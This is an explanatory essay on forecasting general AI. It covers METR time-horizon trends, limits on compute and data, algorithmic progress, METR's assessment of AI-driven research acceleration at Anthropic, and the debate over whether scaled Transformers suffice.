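The time a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it outside software. METR found little connection between the two on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

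### How reliability falls with length

Toby Ord has proposed a simple explanation for why models fail at long tasks. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task's human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance,

*p* = 2^(−*t* / *T*₅₀),

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the *t* at which *p* is 0.8, which is log₂(1/0.8) or 0.32 times *T*₅₀. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

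METR publishes both horizons, so its figures allow a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, and tdo (2025) quotes those for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
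| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Both models are much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. For example, a model's success rate might halve with every ten hours of task length on half the tasks, and with every 30 minutes on the other half. Each half would follow Ord's formula exactly, but across all the tasks the model would have a 50% horizon of about 97 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21.

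Repeated runs support this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would expect 60% if the attempts were independent and each had the success rate for tasks of that length. When a model fails a two-hour task, the task usually includes something the model can't do, so running it again seldom helps.

Ord's formula may still hold within a single kind of task, but it overstates reliability when used to summarize METR's data. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, his formula gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while a logistic curve with GPT-5's ratio gives only 3 or 4 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

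In the table, the 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. This difference may be noise, since METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the long run.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

A full-time month is about 167 hours of work. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

time to reach a month = doubling time × log₂(167 / present horizon).

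This takes 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. The 80% horizon needs 5.8 doublings from a plausible starting point of 3 hours, which is 16 hours scaled by GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours at 50% | From 3 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 months | 17 months |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 15 months | 25 months |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 22 months | 37 months |

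These dates run from March 2027 to June 2029, counting from May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour figure. The choice of success rate matters about as much as the choice of trend. If we used Claude Opus 4.5's lower ratio, the 80% horizon would start at 1.5 hours, and every entry in the last column would grow by one doubling time.

The starting point is itself very uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months at a doubling time of 131 days.

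So far, simple extrapolation has predicted slower progress than has occurred. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the measurement was noisy. A single noisy result is also weak evidence for a faster trend, although the revised doubling times support one too.

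It is harder to say whether the growth will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. METR doesn't try to fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data can't rule out a ceiling that models have yet to approach. Slower growth in compute could also lengthen the doubling time well before models reach any ceiling.

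### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites several differences that METR itself lists. The tasks don't require working with anyone else, few limit the resources a model can use, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. Witkin also criticises METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans, which come from a small sample that he considers biased towards METR's peers.

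If METR's testers took twice as long as ordinary professionals on every task, every horizon would halve and each forecast date would be one doubling time later, or four months on the trend since 2023. METR suspects that its times are too long, because its testers knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem for a forecast, because performance on messy work could be improving at a different rate.

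OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help, with success rates each month for two ranges of task length. If the ranges are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through each month's two rates gives a rough time horizon, which can be compared with METR's as a partial check.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
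|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

At a 50% success rate, the time horizon on real work is about a seventh of Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, but it doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are fragile because they extend a curve drawn through two points to tasks about a tenth as long as the ones that OpenAI reports.

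*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger claim from similar data. Naam takes OpenAI's and Google's internal figures from OpenAI's report and the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and compares them with horizons predicted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the predictions for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, he predicts 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply company horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 12 minutes is close to the 16 in the table, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data seems reasonable.

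The other side of his comparison is weaker. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement but a conversion from an index score, and it lies beyond the range where METR considers its own measurements reliable. The conversion ratio also changes fourfold depending on which models he uses. OpenAI's agents fall short of the 3 hours estimated for Claude Mythos Preview by a factor of 11 to 15. That gap is still very large, and the true one is probably larger, since OpenAI's October agents should be more capable than a model from the spring.

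Naam's addendum considers three objections, including that the index may be the wrong basis for the prediction and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. The first has some force because the conversion is uncertain. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle the second, because Anthropic has not published comparable success rates and has redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

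The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Research often involves trying things that turn out not to work, while most of METR's tasks have been completed by a person. If no one can do 15% of a company's tasks, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could explain much of the shortfall in the 80% horizon, and perhaps that horizon's slow growth too. They explain less of the shortfall at 50%, which is smaller but still large.

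Averages over all research work also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% on communication tasks and 58% on analytical ones. METR mainly tests coding, yet some coding was among the agents' weakest work. Task length evidently predicts success much less well inside a company than in METR's collection.

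Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tested six models on tasks taken from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of employees, even though two had the highest scores on its index. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart as a reason to distrust forecasts that extend such indices. The OpenAI data support a narrower conclusion. If the 50% horizon on real work is a seventh as long as METR's but grows at the same rate, it reaches any given length about a year later. The forecast fails only if progress toward high reliability on real work has stalled, as the 80% figures suggest.

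### Which horizon would count as general AI

A forecaster who accepts the trend still has to choose the task length at which AI would count as general. A month is a common choice, perhaps because many projects can be divided into month-long pieces. But the pieces need to fit together, and someone has to notice when the plan is wrong. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. A year of research or of running a business is long in this sense, and a model with a one-month horizon would fail at it more often than not.

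Someone could reasonably require tasks that take a person a year (2,000 hours) or a 40-year career (80,000 hours) instead of a month. A year is 3.6 doublings longer than a month, and a career is 8.9 doublings longer. Choosing a career instead of a month delays the forecast date by a little over three years at 131 days per doubling, and by almost five at 196 days. Because growth is rapid, a very large uncertainty about the target becomes a small one in years, as with estimates of the compute required.

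There may also be no particular task length that matters. A person who can manage a six-month project can often manage a two-year one, because they have already learned to plan, keep records and recover from mistakes. If AI systems acquire those skills too, longer tasks might be no harder for them than shorter ones, as is nearly the case for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. The horizon would then grow very fast. Nobody has data on tasks long enough to test this.

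A long horizon on software would not be enough for general AI, which has to do nearly all intellectual work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 131 days, a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter lags by 6.6 doublings, or 2.4 years. This estimate applies only to fields where the horizon is growing at a similar rate. METR has only just begun to test models on work such as choosing research questions, and there is no trend yet to extend.

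## 2024–2026: whether compute, data and better algorithms will keep coming

Forecasts based on task length assume that the tasks AI can complete will keep doubling in length at a steady rate. That rate depends on how quickly developers add compute, find training data and improve their methods. The extrapolated dates are too early if any of these slows down, and may be too late if AI takes over much of the research.

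### How large a training run could be in 2030

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that a developer could carry out in 2030. They looked separately at electric power, chips, data, and the delay as signals pass through the network. The last column compares their estimates with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
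|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

The power estimates are based on how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt can power about 700,000 chips of the 2023 generation, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days, the run uses 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues expected more efficient chips and longer runs by 2030, which raises the total for one gigawatt to about 10²⁸.

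Delay matters because training updates the parameters one step at a time, and each update needs a pass forwards and backwards through every layer. Extra chips can't shorten a pass below a minimum time, so a run of a few months can fit only a limited number of updates. Developers can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount, adding more hardly helps.

Taking the limits together, Sevilla and colleagues thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and compute growing fourfold a year from GPT-4's release would reach it in late 2029. The trend could therefore continue until about the end of the decade, but not much longer. In autumn 2026, METR saw no sign in Anthropic's internal data that training compute would hold back progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident of this.

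### Who pays for the compute

Money may limit the growth of compute more than physical constraints do. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before. Growing compute fourfold each year then requires tripling spending each year. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. Tripling that annually gives about $80 billion in 2027, $250 billion in 2028 and more than $2 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure would be several percent of the US economy.

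Revenue could cover this if it kept growing as fast as it has. If it grew 4.1-fold a year, as the AI Futures Project extrapolates, the leading companies would earn over $20 trillion a year by late 2030. But they could earn that much only if AI were already doing a large share of the world's work. A forecast that extends the compute trend to 2030 therefore assumes much of the economic success it is supposed to predict.

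Construction time is another reason to expect slower growth. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger data centres take longer to plan and build, and that investors will want to see returns from one before paying for one ten times larger. Growth would then slow gradually, well before anyone ran out of power or chips.

### What slower growth in compute would do to the horizon

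Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would delay METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. The horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ.

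Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate can stay constant only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, so efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of the budget, then

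growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, and the growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, because it slows the larger training runs and the search for better methods together.

The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate.

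To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same methods and differ mainly in compute. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the remaining variation in the horizon, and 95% after correcting for how far each model was from the best balance of size and data. The evidence is thin because it covers only two families and most of the horizons were converted from benchmark scores. The curve also flattened somewhat at the top.

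The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, reported by The Information, and then holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute growth follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, they reach it 7 years later than on the simple trend.

The more demanding milestone is delayed more because more of its doublings come after the slowdown. If compute growth drops to a third of its old rate, each doubling of the horizon takes 21 months instead of 7, so every doubling after the slowdown adds 14 months of delay. GPT-5's 80% horizon is about two and a half doublings behind its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, reaching a given horizon at 80% success is delayed by nearly three years more than reaching it at 50%. If γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening suggests,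 the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would arrive 7 years late instead of 2.

The slowdown matters less if it begins after AI reaches the milestone. Whitfill and colleagues started from the trend since 2019, but horizons have grown faster than that. If the faster trends continue from Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon in May 2026, AI would reach a month-long horizon at 50% success during 2027, before a slowdown in 2028 could affect the date. The slowdown would still delay a month-long horizon at 80% success on the slower trends, and it would delay a year-long horizon by much more.

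The model also assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut the horizon's growth by about 45%. AI researchers could change it a great deal, because their number can grow much faster than a company's staff. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until AI researchers have that effect.

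### How much text there is

Larger training runs also need more data. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the rest more than once. They expected developers to exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032.

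How much compute the stock of text can support depends on how many tokens a developer uses per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20, training compute is 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so three times as much text supports a run with nine times as much compute.

| Usable text (tokens) | Largest run at 20 tokens per parameter (FLOP) | Largest run at 100 tokens per parameter (FLOP) |
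|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 trillion | 3 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁸ |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with about 1,350 times GPT-4's compute would use all the text in the central estimate of the stock. Compute growing fourfold a year would reach that level in 2028. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Sevilla and colleagues considered feasible would need about 800 trillion tokens. Developers who train small models on a lot of text to make answers cheaper use up the stock at a lower level of compute. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than 100 per parameter.

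The shift to reinforcement learning has made these dates less important. A model practising mathematics needs problems and a way to check its answers, not new web pages. If most training compute now goes to reinforcement learning, total compute can keep growing for some time after pre-training runs short of text.

### Using text again

Developers can train on the same text several times, but each pass teaches the model less. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the loss of value in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that *R* repetitions of a text of *U* tokens, after the first pass, are worth as much as

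*U* + *U* · *R** · (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R**))

tokens of fresh text, where *R** is about 15.4.

| Passes through the text | Worth as much fresh text as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 passes |
| 4 | 3.7 passes |
| 10 | 7.8 passes |
| 40 | 15.2 passes |
| no limit | 16.4 passes |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text. After about forty passes, more repetition adds almost nothing. The estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition, so it can't simply be multiplied by these gains. The experiments were also small. A much larger model can memorise a text in fewer passes, so repetition might stop helping sooner at the scale that matters for forecasts.

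### Text written by models

Models can also write training text for other models, but errors may accumulate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. Each generation predicted genuine text less well than the last, and rare content disappeared first. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original articles in every generation's training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that the error stays bounded if developers add synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it.

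Synthetic text need not ruin a model, but it may not be able to replace human text. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output gets no new information. New information can come from a test that separates good output from bad, such as the automatic checks that DeepSeek used for R1. For example, a developer could have a model write a million proofs and then train it on the valid ones.

There is no automatic test for the quality of a business strategy or a history essay. Human graders can judge these, but they are slow and sometimes prefer answers that merely sound good. Synthetic data therefore helps most in fields where answers can be checked automatically, which are the fields where models are already strongest. That is enough to keep benchmark scores rising, since most benchmarks have checkable answers, but general AI also has to do work that can't be checked this way.

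### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in compute or data, but estimates of how fast they improve range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. Later work at Epoch AI, using a combined benchmark score, estimated about sixfold a year. In late 2025, Aaron Scher estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier leading model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, a decline he called catch-up progress.

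These estimates measure different things. Benchmark scores include what a model gains after pre-training, such as learning to reason at length, while loss leaves out most of it. Catch-up progress also includes savings that depend on someone else's larger model. If a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, the small model seems to need little compute because the calculation leaves out the large one. This helps the company match an existing ability with less compute, but it doesn't help anyone reach a new one. The gain from a new design can also depend on scale, as with the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

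Whitfill and colleagues estimated the yearly rate of algorithmic progress from growth in the time horizon. In rounded figures, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If the horizon grows as effective compute raised to the power γ, and γ is 0.454, effective compute must grow by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14-fold, a year. If training compute grew fourfold, algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. The paper's estimate is 3.5, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

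METR found a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, for which the same calculation gives 18-fold a year. The arrival of reasoning models presumably explains part of the jump from 3.4 to 18. But the calculation also magnifies any error in the doubling time or in γ, so researchers probably disagree less about what happened than the range of published estimates suggests.

A forecaster who puts the highest rate of algorithmic progress into an older calculation also has to recalculate how much effective compute each step takes. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, effective compute grew by far more between GPT-2 and GPT-4 than the 300,000-fold in the 80,000 Hours estimate, and another step of the same size needs that larger increase too. As long as compute and algorithms both keep their past pace, the next step takes as long as the last one, whichever rate is right.

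The effect of a slowdown in compute depends on how fast algorithms improve. With threefold algorithmic progress and fourfold growth in compute, compute supplies 56% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. With 60-fold algorithmic progress, it supplies only 25%. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, this growth would fall by more than half in the first case and by a quarter in the second. But algorithmic progress might slow too, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

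### Inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to infer the pace of research from finished models. METR had much better evidence when it studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

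METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's benchmark scores grew before and after October 2025. The scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

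METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be making its research about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

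AI's role in the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom makes important contributions on its own. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents gave them little thought, and an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

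### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Even people who saw the evidence found it ambiguous. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to say by how much.

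The index covers tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace is 25% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration would shrink from 1.9 to about 1.5. But METR noted that some of the growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index had sometimes understated the change in what models could do in practice.

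The result depends heavily on models the public has not seen. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7, and newer unreleased models raised the figure to 1.9. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, someone could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Epoch AI's public index fits that reading fairly well, since its best score rose about as fast after GPT-5 as before. Benjamin Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that the indices differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives the top of Epoch AI's. If so, the acceleration is strongest in the skills AI research uses, which a feedback loop would need.

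The finding surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

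Whether the acceleration continues matters more to a forecast than how large it is. Suppose general AI is ten years away at the old pace.

| Pace from now on | Years to general AI |
|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 |
| 1.3 times the old pace | 7.7 |
| 1.9 times | 5.3 |
| 3 times | 3.3 |
| 1.9 times, then doubling every year | 2.2 |

METR's finding alone supports only a faster but constant pace at one company, while the last row requires AI to keep speeding up the research that improves AI.

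### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give a version of their model in which algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. A 1% increase in research labour eventually raises efficiency by α · λ/β percent, where α is the weight of labour in research. They cite estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which give an increase of 0.64%.

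If AI did all of the research on a fixed number of chips, a 1% gain in efficiency would let the same chips run 1% more AI researchers, who would add another 0.64%. That gain would add 0.41%, and so on. The gains would keep shrinking, and their total would approach 2.75%. If the product of α and λ/β were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before, and progress would accelerate without any new chips. Economists and forecasters call this a software-only singularity. With α at 0.67, it would require a λ/β of at least 1.5.

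The gap between 0.95 and 1.5 is too small to settle the matter. The estimates come from a single company and a short period, and the calculation counts only the number of AI researchers. Each round adds more if better methods also make each researcher more capable, and less if the researchers can't work without larger experiments.

Even a product below 1 allows a large, lasting speed-up as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. If compute grows fourfold a year and research staff 1.6-fold, as OpenAI's has, then by these figures replacing human researchers entirely with AI would eventually make effective compute grow about 2.4 times as fast as before, measured in orders of magnitude. Anthropic seems to have already reached a speed-up of about two while AI is still mainly an assistant, which may mean that the estimates of λ/β are too low. But a sudden jump in research labour also speeds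 up progress temporarily, until ideas become harder to find, and a single year of data isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

Bottlenecks could stop the process earlier, since faster coding does not speed up the rest of the work. In a discussion of a model by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader thinks faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, though about the same share of them turn out to be good. Progress would then rise with the number of tests, provided there was enough compute to run them.

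OpenAI's success rates and METR's tests of judgement show that AI still does much research work badly. METR nevertheless foresaw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the following twelve months in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. This is weak evidence that none exists, because METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend counts the tasks that AI has already taken over, and if the remaining ones are the hardest, AI will take them over later than the trend suggests.

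### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers and governments can also decide to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump opposed it.

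The call did not stop Anthropic's own training, and the company finished its newest internal model between September and October. Amodei may still have been sincere, since he had asked for a collective slowdown and a company that stops alone may only lose its lead. But Anthropic's continued training suggests that a public commitment to slow down is not yet a good reason to change a forecast.

The effect of a real slowdown would depend on its form. A three-month halt to all training would delay every later milestone by about three months, or less if researchers kept improving their methods in the meantime. An agreement that halved the rate of progress would double the time remaining, turning a five-year forecast into a ten-year one. A halt in public releases might not delay anything, because companies could keep using their newest models internally for research.

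The scaling formulas have no term for such decisions, so a forecaster has to estimate their probability separately, using political judgement. Someone who expects general AI in 2032 and sees a 30% chance of a two-year halt before then should move their average date about seven months later.

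## 2022–2026: the dispute over whether scaled Transformers are enough

Many researchers doubt that methods like today's can reach general AI. If such methods can't, the pace of progress won't determine when it arrives. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

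The survey drew 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics and just over half from North America. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not represent the field. Only about half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but the survey and the poll used different questions and samples, so the gap does not show that opinion has shifted.

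It is also unclear what the respondents were rejecting. Some may have meant larger Transformers with pre-training alone, while others may have meant today's combined methods, which add reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and stored notes. Someone can reject both and still expect deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to produce general AI after one more discovery. No leading company now relies on pre-training alone, so arguments against that approach may not apply to current systems.

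### Whether predicting text yields a model of the world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that an intelligent system must be able to predict what its actions will do. He told a conference in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He accepts that they are becoming very good at writing code, but told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

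LeCun wants to build world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. He proposed a design for them in a 2022 position paper, whose abstract appears in Benzon's *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), one network turns the input so far into a list of numbers, another does the same for what comes next, and a third predicts the later list from the earlier one. A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move, while JEPA can leave out such details.

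A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, moved objects it had never seen, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. V-JEPA 2 is itself built from Transformers, so LeCun's objection is to what language models learn to predict, not to the Transformer architecture.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives his figures. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes, at 2 megabytes a second. A language model's 20 trillion training tokens, at 3 bytes each, come to about 60 terabytes.

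This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive and children born blind still develop general intelligence. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times a four-year-old's waking life, but did not reach a four-year-old's understanding. Children evidently learn much more from each hour, and adding video alone would not close that gap.

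*From Tokens to States*, a 2026 reply to LeCun, argues that he confuses a model's output with its internal representation. It cites OthelloGPT, a small Transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that suited the new one. Predicting tokens can therefore produce a usable model of a simple world.

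A Transformer can predict well under familiar conditions even if its model of the world is inaccurate, but its predictions can fail when conditions change. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on taxi routes in New York, and it gave valid directions almost every time. But the street map they reconstructed from its answers contained roads that do not exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

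*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes a more careful case for LeCun's side. It says that world models make mistakes too, and that their main advantage is that they explicitly track the state of the world, which lets a system notice and correct its errors. Language models can do some of this in writing. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of new games in its own shorthand, which it used to track the state of play and plan moves.

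### Whether the reasoning is reliable

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks often fail on problems unlike those they trained on. In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, he cites a review from Caltech and Stanford that lists many kinds of reasoning failure. Such a list shows that failures persist across many tasks, but not how often they happen or whether they are becoming rarer.

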